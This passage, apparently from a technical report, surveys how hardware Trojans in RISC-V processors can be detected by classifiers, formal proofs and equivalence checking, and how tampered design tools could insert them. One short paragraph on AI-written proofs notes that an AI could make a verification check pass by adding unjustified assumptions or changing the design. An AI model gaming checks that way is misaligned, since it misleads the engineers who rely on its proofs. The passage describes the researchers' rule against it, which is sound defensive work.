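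This was an easy case, however, because the component is essentially a lookup table, where extra storage stands out more than it would in a processor. One of the suspicious signals was also named "trojan_armed". The 87.73% that Saha and colleagues report is the share of factual claims in VeriChat's answers to hardware-security questions that were correct, not its Trojan detection rate.

### Known Trojans and new ones

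A contest at the 2025 International Conference on Computer-Aided Design gives a better idea of false alarms, because it included clean designs. Cadence, which makes chip-design software, supplied 60 hidden netlists, 40 with a Trojan and 20 without. The contestants knew the ten types of Trojan in advance and had labelled examples. According to Nader Tehrani, Davoodi and Topaloglu (2026), in *Demystifying Gate-Level Localization of RTL Trojans*, the top five teams still raised false alarms on 30% of the clean netlists.

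Nader Tehrani and colleagues did better with hand-written rules, generally one for each type of Trojan. Each rule searches the netlist for a pattern that type of Trojan leaves, such as a long chain of storage elements with a particular kind of gate between them. The rules found 96% of the Trojan gates and wrongly flagged one of the 20 clean netlists. Checking all 60 netlists took less than a minute. For comparison, the team trained the language model BERT on the contest's 30 public netlists. It found 83% of the Trojan gates, but only about a fifth of the gates it flagged belonged to a Trojan.

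This is a good result for catching known Trojans, as antivirus software catches known viruses, but it is much weaker evidence that the rules would catch new ones. The team worked out the rules from the published code of the same ten types, and some rules depend on related wires sharing a name, which an attacker could change. An open processor project could still run such rules on every pull request with almost no effort, to stop anyone from copying in a published Trojan.

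### From benchmarks to whole processors

Popryho, Pal and Partin-Vaisband (2025), in *Automated Hardware Trojan Insertion in Industrial-Scale Designs*, tested whether learned detectors still work on large chips. They built seven designs with between 30,000 and 1.78 million nodes and had a program insert Trojan-like patterns in places where signals are hard to control or observe. They then tried three detectors that had learned from Trust-Hub:

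- HW2VEC, a graph neural network, noticed some rare signals in the smallest design but pointed to the wrong place for the trigger. On the next design, it was no better than chance for the rarest signals. It could not process the four largest at all.
- Netwise, which summarizes the neighbourhood of each signal, coped with medium-sized designs and became less sensitive on the four largest.
- NetVGE, which gives extra weight to rarely used signals, handled designs of up to 1.78 million nodes with an accuracy of 49–70%. It highlighted parts of the affected areas without locating the exact trigger.

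The failure may occur because a trigger and its payload can be many gates apart, and a graph network needs another round of combining for each step between them. The memory this takes grows quickly on a large chip. Engineers can save memory by cutting the graph into pieces, but the cut may separate the trigger from the payload.

The finding is fairly convincing because Netwise and NetVGE come from the same research group, which had no reason to make them look bad. But the test was deliberately hard. The program learned to prefer insertions that would be hard to detect, and the patterns were harmless stand-ins that leave every signal unchanged, so a real payload might leave more to find.

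The same group published a partial answer in July 2026. In *ADVERSARIAL*, Popryho, Pal and Partin-Vaisband (2026) present a detector that needs no labelled examples of Trojans. It rewrites the netlist using only two-input AND gates and inversions, and merges identical pieces. A model then learns which connection patterns recur throughout the design, and the tool ranks every node by how unusual its connections are. An untampered processor is very repetitive, so a Trojan's trigger should rank near the top.

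The group tested it on whole processors, including Ibex and mor1kx, and on chips that combine PicoRV32 with encryption circuits. The largest of these chips has 9.87 million nodes. In each case, the top 10% of the ranking contained about 90% of the Trojan's nodes. For Ibex, a reviewer would have to read about 1,400 nodes to find 23 of the Trojan's 26, which is tedious but possible. For the largest chip, a reviewer would have to read 987,000 nodes to find 154 that belong to the Trojan, or about one in 6,400.

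| Detector | Test designs | Trojans found | False alarms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TrojanLoC | 4,407 single modules | 99% of tampered modules | Roughly 4% of clean modules |
| Top five contest teams | 60 netlists with known types of Trojan | 92% of Trojan gates | 30% of clean netlists |
| Hand-written rules | The same 60 netlists | 96% of Trojan gates | 1 of 20 clean netlists |
| NetVGE | Large designs, up to 1.78 million nodes | Parts of the affected areas, at 49–70% accuracy | Not reported separately |
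| ADVERSARIAL | Processors and larger chips, 14,000 to 9.87 million nodes | About 90% of Trojan nodes, in the top 10% of the ranking | 98% to 99.98% of the nodes in that top 10% |

ADVERSARIAL's results on large designs are oddly uniform. The share of Trojan nodes ranked in the top 10% is 90% for all six of the larger designs, although they differ in size by a factor of 700, and 75% for all six with a simpler model. On small Trust-Hub circuits, the share ranges from 100% to 10%, which is no better than picking nodes at random. Popryho and colleagues suggest that bigger designs are easier because they contain more repetition. That may be true of a chip that is mostly encryption circuitry, but a commercial processor is more varied. It also contains test circuits and power-saving switches that look unusual for legitimate reasons, and the group recommends filtering these out first.

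ADVERSARIAL shows that this kind of analysis can run on a design with millions of nodes and narrow the search for a Trojan. It doesn't determine whether the design contains one, because it produces a ranking even for a clean design.

Attackers can also adapt to machine-learning detectors. *Hardware Design and Security in the Era of Chiplets and LLMs* (Knechtel, Sinanoglu and colleagues, 2026) describes automated systems that restructure circuits until such detectors miss them.

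### Three hundred false alarms

Even a detector that does well in these tests can be frustrating in daily use, because real tampering is rare. Suppose that an open processor project has accepted 10,000 changes, of which exactly one is malicious. The project runs a detector that catches 97% of malicious changes and wrongly flags 3% of honest ones. The expected number of false alarms is

$$9{,}999 \times 0.03 \approx 300$$

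The malicious change is probably also flagged, but it is one of about 301 flagged changes. At an hour each, as in the FANCI contest, checking them all would take one person between seven and eight working weeks.

Suppose the same detector checks 10,000 modules of which 80% contain Trojans, as in TrojanLoC's collection. It correctly flags 7,760 and wrongly flags 60, so more than 99% of its alarms are real. A high score on a benchmark full of Trojans is therefore a poor guide to what maintainers would see.

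For a project like this, reducing false alarms matters much more than catching the last few percent of Trojans. Raising the detection rate from 97% to 100% would still leave 300 false alarms, while cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.03% would leave three. A benchmark like the 2025 contest's is too small to demonstrate such a low rate. Even a detector that raised no alarms on 20 clean netlists might have a true false-alarm rate of up to about 14%, at the 95% confidence level. To show that the rate is below 0.03%, researchers would need to test around 10,000 clean designs without an alarm.

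### When a detector still helps reviewers

Three hundred alarms are a lot to review, but far fewer than 10,000 changes. Where qualified reviewers are scarce, they can use a detector to choose what to read first. This works best if the tool points to particular lines. TrojanLoC usually ranked the true Trojan lines among the top 3–5% in a module, so a reviewer would need to read around six lines in an average test module of about 113.

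Maintainers could also run the tool before and after each proposed change and look only at new warnings, so that they don't have to review the same old debug circuit every week. They could set a lower warning threshold for the few files that control privilege levels and memory protection, because a missed Trojan there would do far more damage than elsewhere, while a false alarm would take no more work to check.

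Using two detectors together helps if they make different mistakes. If each wrongly flags 3% of legitimate changes, independently of the other, both will flag only about nine of the 10,000. The chance that both catch the malicious change is still 94%. In practice, both would wrongly flag more changes than that, because most of these tools tend to flag legitimate logic that is rarely used. FANCI and a good set of tests are a more promising pair, since FANCI is good at detecting triggers rare enough for the tests to miss.

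The main danger is that reviewers relax when a detection tool finds nothing. A detector that misses 3% of the Trojans in its benchmark may miss nearly all of those made by an attacker who has a copy of the detector, and attackers can usually see which tools an open project runs. Reviewers should therefore examine a change more closely if the tool flags it, but no less closely if it doesn't.

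## Can a mathematical proof rule out extra instructions?

A proof can come close to ruling out extra instructions in the source code of a small core. Unlike testing, it can rule out even a 128-bit trigger. Engineers have found an undocumented instruction in an open core this way, and researchers have proved most of Ibex's behavior correct. But these proofs all leave out parts of the chip or assume that certain events never happen, and an attacker could hide a function in those parts or use those events to trigger it.

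### Two properties

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a design satisfies a stated property. To rule out extra instructions, an engineer has to prove two properties. First, every encoding outside an approved list raises an exception and changes nothing else. Second, every approved instruction has exactly its specified effect, regardless of its operands or what the processor did before.

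Let $A$ be the approved list and $R$ the set of states that the core can reach after a reset. A state $s$ includes hidden storage, such as a Trojan's counter, so a property that holds for every $s$ in $R$ holds after every possible history. The manual describes only the part of the state that software can see, $v(s)$. As before, $f(e, s)$ is the state the core produces for encoding $e$. Here $g$ gives the visible state that the manual requires, and $t$ gives the visible state after an ordinary exception. The two properties are

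$$\text{for all } e \notin A \text{ and } s \in R: \quad v(f(e, s)) = t(v(s))$$

$$\text{for all } e \in A \text{ and } s \in R: \quad v(f(e, s)) = g(e, v(s))$$

An exception must change the processor's state, because the processor jumps to the code that handles the exception and records what went wrong. For an illegal instruction on the open CV32E40S core, the *RISC-V Formal Interface* chapter of the CV32E40S User Manual lists two updated control registers, one for the cause and one for the address. The function $t$ allows only the expected changes.

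The words "changes nothing else" matter because a tester who only looks for an exception can miss an illegal instruction's other effects. Ploix, Armstrong and colleagues (2025), in *Comprehensive Formal Verification of Observational Correctness for the CHERIoT-Ibex Processor*, describe such a bug in a version of Ibex with extra memory protection. An illegal form of a load instruction raised the correct exception, but the core still sent the load to memory. If the memory was slow to respond, the core could mix the load's result into another instruction's result.

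The first property isn't enough, because an attacker can tamper with the core without changing how it handles undocumented encodings. Moschos and Keromytis's Trojan changes what an ordinary write does, so every undocumented encoding could still raise an exception on the tampered core.

Accidental bugs can also violate the second property. The FENCE instruction controls the order of memory accesses and should not change any registers. RISC-V reserves some of the instruction's bits, which processors must ignore. Cao, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *QiMeng-TheoremV* that the small open core PicoRV32 treats some of these bits as a register number and sets that register to zero.

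### Connecting a core to its specification

A proof needs a precise version of $g$. For RISC-V, the official version is a model written in Sail, a language for describing instruction sets. The model computes the processor's next state from its current state and the instruction. RISC-V International gave the model official status in 2020, and groups that propose new extensions must now add them to it, though some have received waivers.

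A real core doesn't work one instruction at a time. It may spend several clock cycles on each and have several in progress, so a checker needs to know when an instruction has finished and what it did. The RISC-V Formal Interface (RVFI) is a set of extra output signals for this purpose. When the core retires an instruction, meaning that it finishes it, the core turns on a signal called rvfi_valid and reports the details. YosysHQ's *RISC-V Formal Interface (RVFI)* defines the signals, including:

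- rvfi_order, the instruction's position in the sequence
- rvfi_insn, its encoding
- rvfi_trap, which the core must turn on if it can't decode the encoding as a legal instruction

Other signals report the registers, memory and program counter, the register that holds the address of the current instruction.

YosysHQ's open framework, riscv-formal, uses these reports to check a core in four steps:

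1. An engineer writes a wrapper that connects the core to the framework and usually replaces the memory with a simple model.
2. A script generates a check for each instruction that the core supports. It compares the reported result with the instruction's definition.
3. The script adds checks on the sequence of instructions, for example that each one starts at the address where the previous one said execution would continue.
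4. A program called a solver searches for any sequence of instructions that makes a check fail.

The instruction checks address the second property. For the first, a reviewer also needs to prove that the core reports an exception and no register or memory write whenever rvfi_insn is outside the approved list. The reviewer must then read the code that produces these reports, because an attacker who can edit the core can edit that code too.

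RVFI is also useful for ordinary testing. De Vile describes a free viewer that compares the retired instructions in a recorded run with the specification. The viewer can expose a violation in that run, but it can't rule out violations in other runs.

### Bounded checks and induction

A solver turns the design and the property into a logical formula and looks for values that make the property fail. *Formal Verification for Hardware Security* (Yan, 2025) gives the example of a small program that fails only when $x = 2(y + 10)$. A fuzzer trying random 32-bit numbers would succeed about once in 4.3 billion attempts, but a solver can work out a suitable $x$ from the equation. In other cases, a solver can prove that no values make the property fail, or it may run for so long that the engineer gives up.

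Bounded model checking starts from the reset state and makes one copy of the circuit's logic for each clock cycle. With 50 copies, a solver can check what every possible program does in the first 50 cycles, but it can't find a fault that first appears in cycle 51. Each extra copy makes the solver's formula larger. The checks that riscv-formal generates work this way. *Boosting the Bounds of Symbolic QED for Effective Pre-Silicon Verification* (Ganesan and Nuthakki, 2019) cites a study in which a checker got through only about 30 cycles of a large multicore chip in 24 hours.

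Induction removes this limit. To prove that a property $P$ always holds, the engineer proves two things:

- $P$ holds in the reset state.
- If $P$ holds in any state, it also holds in the next one.

The second step often fails on a correct design, because the solver can start from states that the core never reaches. *CIll* (Su, Bu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a circuit that adds three numbers in two different orders and stores the results in $d_1$ and $d_2$, which should always be equal. The solver finds a state in which they are equal but the partial sums don't match, so $d_1$ and $d_2$ will differ in the next cycle. The real circuit can't reach that state, and an engineer can exclude it by proving a helper invariant, an extra property that always holds. Here, the helper invariant is that the partial sums match.

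A variant called *k*-induction assumes that $P$ has held for *k* consecutive states, which automatically excludes some of the impossible starting points. The engineer usually has to find invariants that exclude the rest, and in a processor proof this can be most of the work.

### A Trojan that waits a million cycles

Suppose a Trojan has a counter, $n$, that starts at zero after a reset and increases by one every clock cycle. When $n$ reaches 1,000,000, the Trojan switches the processor to machine mode. A chip running at one gigahertz reaches that count in a thousandth of a second. The property to prove is that the privilege level changes only when the rules allow it.

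A bounded check of the first 50 cycles passes because $n$ never exceeds 50. An inductive check can start from any state that satisfies the property, so the solver can choose user mode with $n$ = 999,999. The next cycle violates the property, so the check fails after examining a single step, as it would for a counter that took billions of years to finish.

The engineer now has to decide whether the core can reach that state. An engineer who takes it for another false alarm can exclude it either by proving that $n$ always stays below 999,999 or by assuming so without proof.

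| Check | Starting state | Extra condition | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bounded, 50 cycles | Reset | None | Passes and misses the Trojan |
| Induction | Any | None | Fails when $n$ = 999,999 |
| Induction | Any | $n$ < 999,999, which the engineer tries to prove | Fails when $n$ goes from 999,998 to 999,999 |
| Induction | Any | $n$ < 999,999, which the engineer assumes | Passes and misses the Trojan |

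Real proofs rely on assumptions that look reasonable, such as that nobody uses debug mode or that memory always responds within ten cycles. If a Trojan acts only when one of these assumptions is false, the proof will still pass. Reviewers therefore need to read the list of assumptions as carefully as the result.

### Running every instruction twice

Symbolic QED (quick error detection) looks for faults without a specification. It divides the registers into two halves and runs each instruction twice, once in each half. If the halves start with the same values, they should end with the same values. The solver chooses the instructions and the order in which the originals and duplicates run. A Trojan that corrupts only the original or only the duplicate makes the halves differ.

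The first version started from a known state, so it had the same weakness as the 50-cycle check. Ganesan and Nuthakki let the solver choose the starting state and added constraints to prevent false alarms. They inserted 156 Trojans into V-scale, a simple RISC-V core, and 195 into RIDECORE, which executes instructions out of order and can have 64 in progress at once. The Trojans represented attacks from more than 140 papers. The new version found all of them, while the first version found 15% of those in V-scale and 9% of those in RIDECORE.

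The method also found real bugs. In V-scale, writing certain values to a control register put the core into an unspecified privilege level. RIDECORE had three multiplier bugs that appeared only when multiplications ran back to back.

These results for hidden triggers are impressive, but Symbolic QED isn't designed to find extra instructions. Its tests contain only valid instructions, so it doesn't check what an undocumented encoding does. It also misses an instruction that is always wrong in the same way, because both copies of the instruction give the same wrong answer. Its constraints switch off test modes that can write to registers directly. A related method, S²QED, compares two copies of the whole processor and can miss a trigger that activates in both, such as all the registers holding the same number.

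### An undocumented instruction in Rocket

Engineers at Edaptive Computing, which works for the US Department of Defense, used a commercial tool from OneSpin on Rocket. The tool compares a core with a set of formal statements about the RISC-V ISA, then checks that these statements fully determine the core's behaviour. The second step is important for finding extra instructions because, without it, an engineer who forgot to write a statement would not learn what the core does in that case.

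Marchese reports in *Security vulnerabilities and hardware Trojans in RISC V processors* that the tool found eight problems. One was an undocumented instruction, CEASE, that stops the core. Another was that the core sometimes replayed illegal instructions, which could cause unnecessary memory requests. Marchese worked for OneSpin and gives no figures for the effort involved, so the article is weak evidence about how practical the method is. Nothing in it suggests that anyone added CEASE maliciously. But it shows that a proof can find an undocumented instruction in a widely used core without anyone guessing its encoding.

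### Proving Ibex against Sail

Ploix and colleagues built a program that translates Sail into SystemVerilog, a language for chip design and verification. They placed the translated specification beside the CHERIoT-Ibex core and then proved in three stages that the core behaves as the specification requires.

They first checked each instruction. When an instruction leaves the execution stage, the specification computes its expected results from the core's current state. These results travel alongside the instruction, and the solver compares them with every change the core makes to its registers or memory.

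The second stage proves that each instruction starts from the state in which the previous one should have ended. Without this proof, a Trojan could change the state between instructions, and each instruction would still look correct by itself.

Finally, they proved that the comparisons never stop. If they did stop, the core could deviate from the specification afterwards without being detected. Together, the three stages show that the core sends memory exactly the requests that the specification requires, for as long as it runs.

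The team found around 30 bugs in CHERIoT-Ibex, nearly all in the new memory-protection features. They verified plain Ibex the same way and found two bugs. One was a nearly harmless decoding error. The other was that after a certain instruction changed the memory-protection settings, the core checked the next instruction against the old settings.

This is probably the most complete proof of a public core that companies actually use, but it leaves several places for a hidden function:

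- It forbids debug mode and leaves out performance counters and some other control registers.
- It doesn't prove that multiplication and division give the right results.
- It turns off the bit-manipulation extension, in which another group found a bug.
- It assumes that memory responds within ten cycles.
- It skips the main checks when an instruction accesses an unknown control register.

The last exclusion is worrying because the hidden instruction that Domas found in the VIA C3 worked only after software changed a control register. The proof also assumes that the core and the specification agree at the first comparison.

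The Ibex proof also doesn't show that every unlisted encoding raises an exception, because Ploix and colleagues changed the specification to accept some encodings that don't exactly match any instruction. RISC-V allows this, and the change makes sense if the aim is to show that Ibex conforms to RISC-V. A reviewer looking for extra instructions could repeat the proof with a strict list of encodings and investigate each failure.

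### Proving that secrets don't leak

A core can execute every instruction correctly and still reveal secrets through how long the instructions take. Ploix and colleagues point out that their method can't detect such leaks. The method described in *VeriCHERI* (2024) can, and it found a timing leak in CHERIoT-Ibex that could reveal a little information about any word in memory.

VeriCHERI builds on unique program execution checking (UPEC). UPEC compares two copies of the design that start in the same state, except for secret data in protected memory. The solver then looks for a difference that an attacker's program could notice, including one in timing. If there is none, the program runs identically whatever the secret is.

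*Processor Hardware Security Vulnerabilities and their Detection by Unique Program Execution Checking* (2018) reports tests on several variants of Rocket. UPEC caught all the leaks and also found that the original design's memory-protection unit violated the ISA. It should also catch a hidden instruction that reads protected memory, if the assumptions let the solver use that instruction. It wouldn't catch one that corrupts an ordinary program's results without revealing a secret.

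### How large a core can a proof handle?

The largest out-of-order core in these studies is BOOM, which has a ten-stage pipeline and can start several instructions at once. *A Scalable Formal Verification Methodology for Data-Oblivious Hardware* (2023) uses a method related to UPEC to check whether an instruction's data can affect its timing. Some proofs on BOOM took more than 20 hours until the researchers adapted the method to the design. *Okapi* (2023) reports a UPEC proof that took 41 minutes on a version of BOOM with added protection against leaks. Neither result shows that BOOM's instructions compute the right answers.

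The proofs on BOOM also show how an assumption can hide a real problem. Some of the UPEC work assumed that BOOM starts instructions it later cancels only when it has predicted a branch wrongly. *RTL Verification for Secure Speculation Using Contract Shadow Logic* (2024) dropped this assumption and found attacks that UPEC had not reported.

Lee and Kang (2026) have gone furthest in proving how instructions behave, in *Formal Verification of an Out-of-Order Multiprocessor*. They proved that any number of their out-of-order cores, connected to a shared memory, behave as the RISC-V ISA allows for every program. But they designed the core themselves, and it is simpler than BOOM. It starts one instruction at a time and lacks register renaming, a standard technique for running more instructions in parallel.

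| Core | Property | Bugs found | Effort | Main exclusions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| V-scale and RIDECORE | Original and duplicate instructions agree | 5 real bugs and all 351 inserted Trojans | Up to 5 minutes per Trojan on V-scale and 2 hours on RIDECORE | Undocumented encodings, test modes |
| Rocket | Behaviour matches a complete set of statements about RISC-V | 8 problems, including CEASE | Not reported | Most timing leaks |
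| CHERIoT-Ibex and Ibex | Memory requests match Sail | About 30 in CHERIoT-Ibex, 2 in Ibex | Engineers found nearly all invariants by hand | Debug mode, unknown control registers, results of multiplication |
| Rocket | Secret data doesn't affect an attacker's program | Timing leaks and a memory-protection bug | 35 minutes to 3 hours of computing for the main proofs | Errors that don't reveal secrets |
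| Lee and Kang's own core | Any program behaves as the ISA allows | An error in a draft specification | AI agents wrote most of the proof | Caches, some memory instructions |

So a full proof is realistic for a small controller like Ibex. For a fast core like BOOM, a buyer can currently get proofs of particular security properties and a thorough search for bugs, but not a proof that the core has no extra instructions.

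### What a proof can miss

A correct proof can still rely on a wrong specification. If Sail and the core contain the same mistake, comparing them won't reveal it. The specification can also have gaps. Su and colleagues proved that PicoRV32 passes the checks that riscv-formal generates, apart from those for actual multiplication and division, yet Cao and colleagues found the FENCE bug in the same core. The checks probably didn't catch it because riscv-formal has no instruction check for FENCE. Leung's port of the framework to another design language, *riscv-formal-nmigen*, explicitly leaves that check out. Using several specifications helps. VeriCHERI, for example, directly specifies which memory a program must not reach and doesn't need a full description of every instruction.

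Custom extensions need their own specifications. *LACE* (2026), a system in which language models add instructions to RISC-V cores, uses riscv-formal because a reference model written by a language model may contain errors. Somebody still has to define each new instruction correctly, but the definition is short enough for a person to review. A buyer who doesn't need the extension can ask for a core without it. *rvsail 0.15.0*, a small open tool, generates checks from the Sail model, so an extension already in that model needs no separate definition.

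Many proofs cover only the core. Ploix and colleagues verified a configuration of Ibex that has no cache, and Lee and Kang replaced the caches with a simple description of memory. Lee and Kang expect that adding caches would be straightforward, because other researchers have already verified some. Until someone adds them, the proof does not cover a Trojan in a cache. This would matter for CVA6, which imports one of its caches from another project.

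Debug ports and other circuits outside the core are harder to check. *MCU-Wide Timing Side Channels and Their Detection* (2023) extends UPEC to the rest of a microcontroller, which partly solves the problem for leaks. For other behaviour, Ploix and colleagues suggest ordinary testing of the features that Sail doesn't describe. This is reasonable for accidental bugs, but tests can miss behaviour that only a secret trigger activates. A chipmaker could remove the debug port from the final product, but faults would then be harder to diagnose.

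The software that checks the proof could also be wrong. Ploix and colleagues used Jasper, a commercial tool whose users can't easily inspect how it reaches a result. Proof assistants such as Lean and Rocq reduce this risk by checking each step with a small program called a kernel, so a reader doesn't have to trust the person or AI that wrote the proof. But the kernel doesn't check whether the theorem describes the real core. Cao and colleagues needed another program to translate PicoRV32 into Lean, and they compared its output with standard simulators to look for errors. An undetected error in the translation could still lead to a valid proof about a slightly different processor.

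### Do AI-written proofs reduce the work?

Evidence from 2026 suggests that they save human work on small cores, although none of the studies measured how many hours. The clearest case is the search for helper invariants, which Ploix and colleagues did mostly by hand.

Su and colleagues used ChatGPT-5.2 to propose invariants. They started with 222 riscv-formal checks for three small cores, NERV, PicoRV32 and SERV. Existing tools could not prove 76 of them within five hours. The language model read the RTL, looked at the states in which induction failed and proposed invariants to exclude them. A conventional solver then tested each proposal. This proved all 43 previously unproved checks for NERV and PicoRV32, though one finished only after its time limit. The NERV checks took 14 to 24 minutes each, and most PicoRV32 checks took between one and four hours.

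The model could also start from the invariants for a similar instruction, though Su and colleagues had to match up the signal names by hand. Most of these proofs took only 10 to 30 minutes.

An AI could make a check pass by assuming whatever it needs, like the engineer in the million-cycle example. Su and colleagues therefore counted a run as a failure if the model added an assumption or changed the design. This is a sensible rule for any project that accepts AI-written proofs, and a program can enforce it.

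The method failed on all 33 hard checks for SERV, which processes numbers one bit at a time and so needs many cycles for each instruction. It also couldn't prove that actual multiplication was correct. The 43 successes include multiplication checks, but in these riscv-formal replaces the arithmetic with simpler operations, so they wouldn't reveal a Trojan inside the multiplier.

Cao and colleagues attempted the larger task of proving in Lean that PicoRV32 matches Sail for 38 basic instructions. Their AI agents wrote an intermediate model that executes one whole instruction per step, tested it with random inputs and then proved that it matched both the core and Sail. This took 13 hours and produced 77,580 lines of proof. Without the intermediate model, the agents had not finished after 24 hours. The result can't apply to the core exactly as published, because the FENCE bug makes the core differ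 from Sail. Someone has to fix or exclude that instruction.

AI can save people the work of writing a proof, but they still have to check that the statement being proved is the right one. In mathematics, a person can often read the statement of a theorem in a few minutes, however long its proof is. The statement for PicoRV32 includes the translated Sail reference, which alone has 56,482 lines, compared with 1,240 for the core.

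Lee and Kang divided the work this way for their out-of-order processor, designing the core, its specifications and the initial invariants themselves while Claude and Codex agents wrote most of the proofs. One agent found a mistake in a draft specification and proposed the correct fix. But when Lee and Kang added atomic instructions, which read and change a memory location in one step, an agent modelled them in an order that didn't match the hardware. The researchers had to suggest a different approach. They also reviewed about 500 lines of AI-written definitions by hand.

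*A Survey on LLM-Integrated Hardware Design Verification* (2026) describes a similar division across the field, in which language models propose invariants and conventional solvers determine whether they are correct. How to generate the properties is less settled. The Stanford tutorial slides *Conclusions and Bigger Picture* still list AI-driven ways of breaking verification into simpler properties as ongoing work.

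AI can also produce designs faster than anyone proves them correct. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (Hickey, 2026) describes how one person and a group of AI agents took a RISC-V chip from an empty repository to submission for manufacture in five weeks. Lean checked every proof in the project, but in the first submitted version, only 288 of the chip's 902 flip-flops, the elements that store its state, came from designs that Lean had checked. AI agents wrote the RTL for the other 614.

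## Do the design tools preserve what was reviewed?

Someone who has all the design files can prove that the tools preserved the logic of the RTL, and the proof covers even a 128-bit trigger. But few outsiders get all the files, and the proof doesn't cover the insides of memories, analogue circuits or the physical wiring. Open tools could let independent parties rebuild the whole layout and compare it with the original, but these tools have sometimes given different results for the same input on the same computer.

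### From clean RTL to a tampered layout

After reviewers have read every line of a core's RTL and found nothing wrong, several programs process it, and the first may run before synthesis. Sauter and colleagues, for example, converted Basilisk's RTL into a single simplified file so that the synthesis program, Yosys, could read it. A tampered converter could add a rule to the decoder, and anyone who used the simplified file as the reference for later checks would miss the addition.

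The synthesis program builds the netlist from cells in a library, which describes what each cell computes, how fast it is and how to draw it, among other things. If a cell's drawing doesn't match its stated function, every chip that uses the cell contains the wrong circuit, even though the netlist looks correct. In the flow built around OpenROAD, an open place-and-route program, the cells' drawings enter the layout in one of the last steps, according to VLSIDA's *OpenROAD Flow Scripts (ORFS) and OpenROAD*. A check that stops at the netlist therefore can't catch a tampered drawing.

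Some circuitry is legitimately added after the RTL is written. Many companies send their RTL or netlist to an outside design house, which produces the layout. These firms usually also offer to add wiring and registers for testing the chip (Sisejkovic, Reimann and colleagues, *Formal Security Guarantees for Trustworthy Hardware Supply Chains*, 2023). A Trojan could hide among these additions, because no one expects to find this circuitry in the RTL.

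The scripts that run the tools may be the easiest target. By changing one line, an attacker can make a tool read a tampered file instead of the reviewed one, without altering the tool.

### Thompson's compiler

Reading a tool's source code isn't enough to show that the tool is safe. Thompson (1984), in *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, explained why with an attack on a compiler, the program that turns source code into a runnable binary. The attack has three steps:

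1. The attacker adds a rule to the source code of the C compiler. When the compiler processes the Unix login program, the rule makes login accept a password that the attacker knows.
2. The attacker adds a second rule, which recognizes the compiler's own source code and inserts both rules into the new compiler.
3. The attacker compiles this source once, installs the resulting binary and deletes both rules from the source.

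The source code of the compiler and the login program is now clean. But people build each new compiler with the old one, so each new compiler binary still contains both rules.

Thompson noted that he could have picked another program that handles programs, or even "hardware microcode". A synthesis program such as Yosys would also work. A C++ compiler builds Yosys, and an older compiler built that one. A tampered compiler could therefore produce a copy of Yosys that adds gates to one particular core, even though the source code of the core, Yosys and the compiler is clean. The attack would be fragile, since its rules must keep matching source code that changes with every release. But compiler tampering is a real threat, and the blog post *Ken Thompson* (2016) lists cases involving Delphi in 2009 and Apple's Xcode in 2015, both of which affected ordinary software.

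An attacker might not need to be so subtle, because even a reviewer who can read a whole core has little chance of reading all of the design tool that processes it. In a 2019 count, the design tool Yosys had 821,466 lines of code, more than 70 times as many as the Leon3 core.

### Malicious versions of each tool

That count comes from *CAD-Base* (Basu, Saeed and colleagues, 2019), which studied what a malicious version of each chip-design tool could do. The researchers modified some tools and used scripts and altered library files to imitate tampered commercial ones. A malicious tool needs a trigger. An accomplice at the chip company could switch on a hidden feature, or the tool could detect a pattern in the design, such as the repeated rounds of AES encryption.

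| Tool | What a malicious version could do | Would a normal design flow catch it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| High-level synthesis, which turns C code into RTL | Add a trigger that halves the number of AES rounds | No, because later checks take the generated RTL as correct |
| Bounded model checker | Check fewer cycles than the engineer asked for | No |
| Logic synthesis | Add a state change that the RTL doesn't define | Yes, through equivalence checking |
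| Place and route | Give the checking tools a clean netlist and put a different circuit in the layout | No |
| Timing analysis | Use false delays, so that circuits that are too slow pass | No |
| Test generation | Leave out tests for places where a foundry could add a Trojan | No, but the foundry has to cooperate |

The first row matters less for Ibex, whose engineers write RTL directly. Rocket and BOOM have a similar weak point, though, because their engineers write in Chisel and a program generates the Verilog from it. If reviewers read the Chisel but later checks start from the Verilog, nobody has checked that the two match.

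The model-checker attack could undermine the bounded proofs that people run on open cores. In one test, a checker examining three cycles missed a Trojan that leaks an AES key, but found it when examining four. Basu and colleagues suggest a simple defence, in which the engineer plants a bug that appears only in the last cycle the tool is supposed to check. If the tool reports no problem, it is stopping early.

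Place and route is the most worrying step in the table for a processor, because the tool could add almost any logic. Basu and colleagues describe this attack without demonstrating it in full. They argue that nobody checks whether the clean netlist matches the layout, and that no software can turn a layout back into a netlist. The second claim seems too strong. Magic, an open layout program, can extract a circuit from a layout, and Netgen, also open, can compare that circuit with a netlist. Engineers run this comparison routinely, but it helps only if they have already checked the netlist. Because place and route legitimately adds buffers and clock circuits, they have to check the final netlist against the RTL, then compare the layout with that same file. If the place-and-route tool supplies a new netlist for the second comparison, the attack still works.

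### Comparing two circuits for every input

Equivalence checking is the reason that the logic-synthesis attack fails. Take a made-up circuit that decides whether a program may write to a page of memory. It allows the write if the page belongs to the program (*a*) and is writable (*b*), or if the core is in machine mode (*c*). This takes two gates:

$$y = (a \text{ AND } b) \text{ OR } c$$

A synthesis program might rearrange this as (*a* OR *c*) AND (*b* OR *c*), which has three gates and gives the same answer as the original for every input. A tampered program might instead produce *a* OR *c*, which does not depend on whether the page is writable.

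| *a* | *b* | *c* | Original | Rearranged | Tampered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | **1** |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 or 1 | 0 or 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The checker connects the same inputs to both circuits and adds a gate that outputs 1 when their results differ. A solver looks for inputs that make this gate output 1. It finds none for the rearranged circuit, but for the tampered one it finds *a* = 1, *b* = 0, *c* = 0, which is a write to a read-only page. The tampered circuit has one gate fewer than the original, so counting gates would not have raised suspicion.

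A real core also has storage elements. The checker normally pairs each one in the RTL with its counterpart in the netlist, then compares the logic that feeds each pair. If both circuits start in the same state and the two elements in each pair always receive the same value, the circuits behave identically in every later cycle. Waiting a million cycles doesn't hide a Trojan, because its effect on any paired element or output shows up as a difference in the logic.

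Checking that the netlist matches the RTL is much easier than proving that a core matches the ISA, because the RTL serves as the specification and matching registers between the two designs usually makes helper invariants unnecessary. Basu and colleagues cite a commercial checker that can handle a design with a million gates in under an hour. But the check shows only that the netlist does what the RTL does, so it won't detect anything a malicious contributor added to the RTL.

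### What complicates the check

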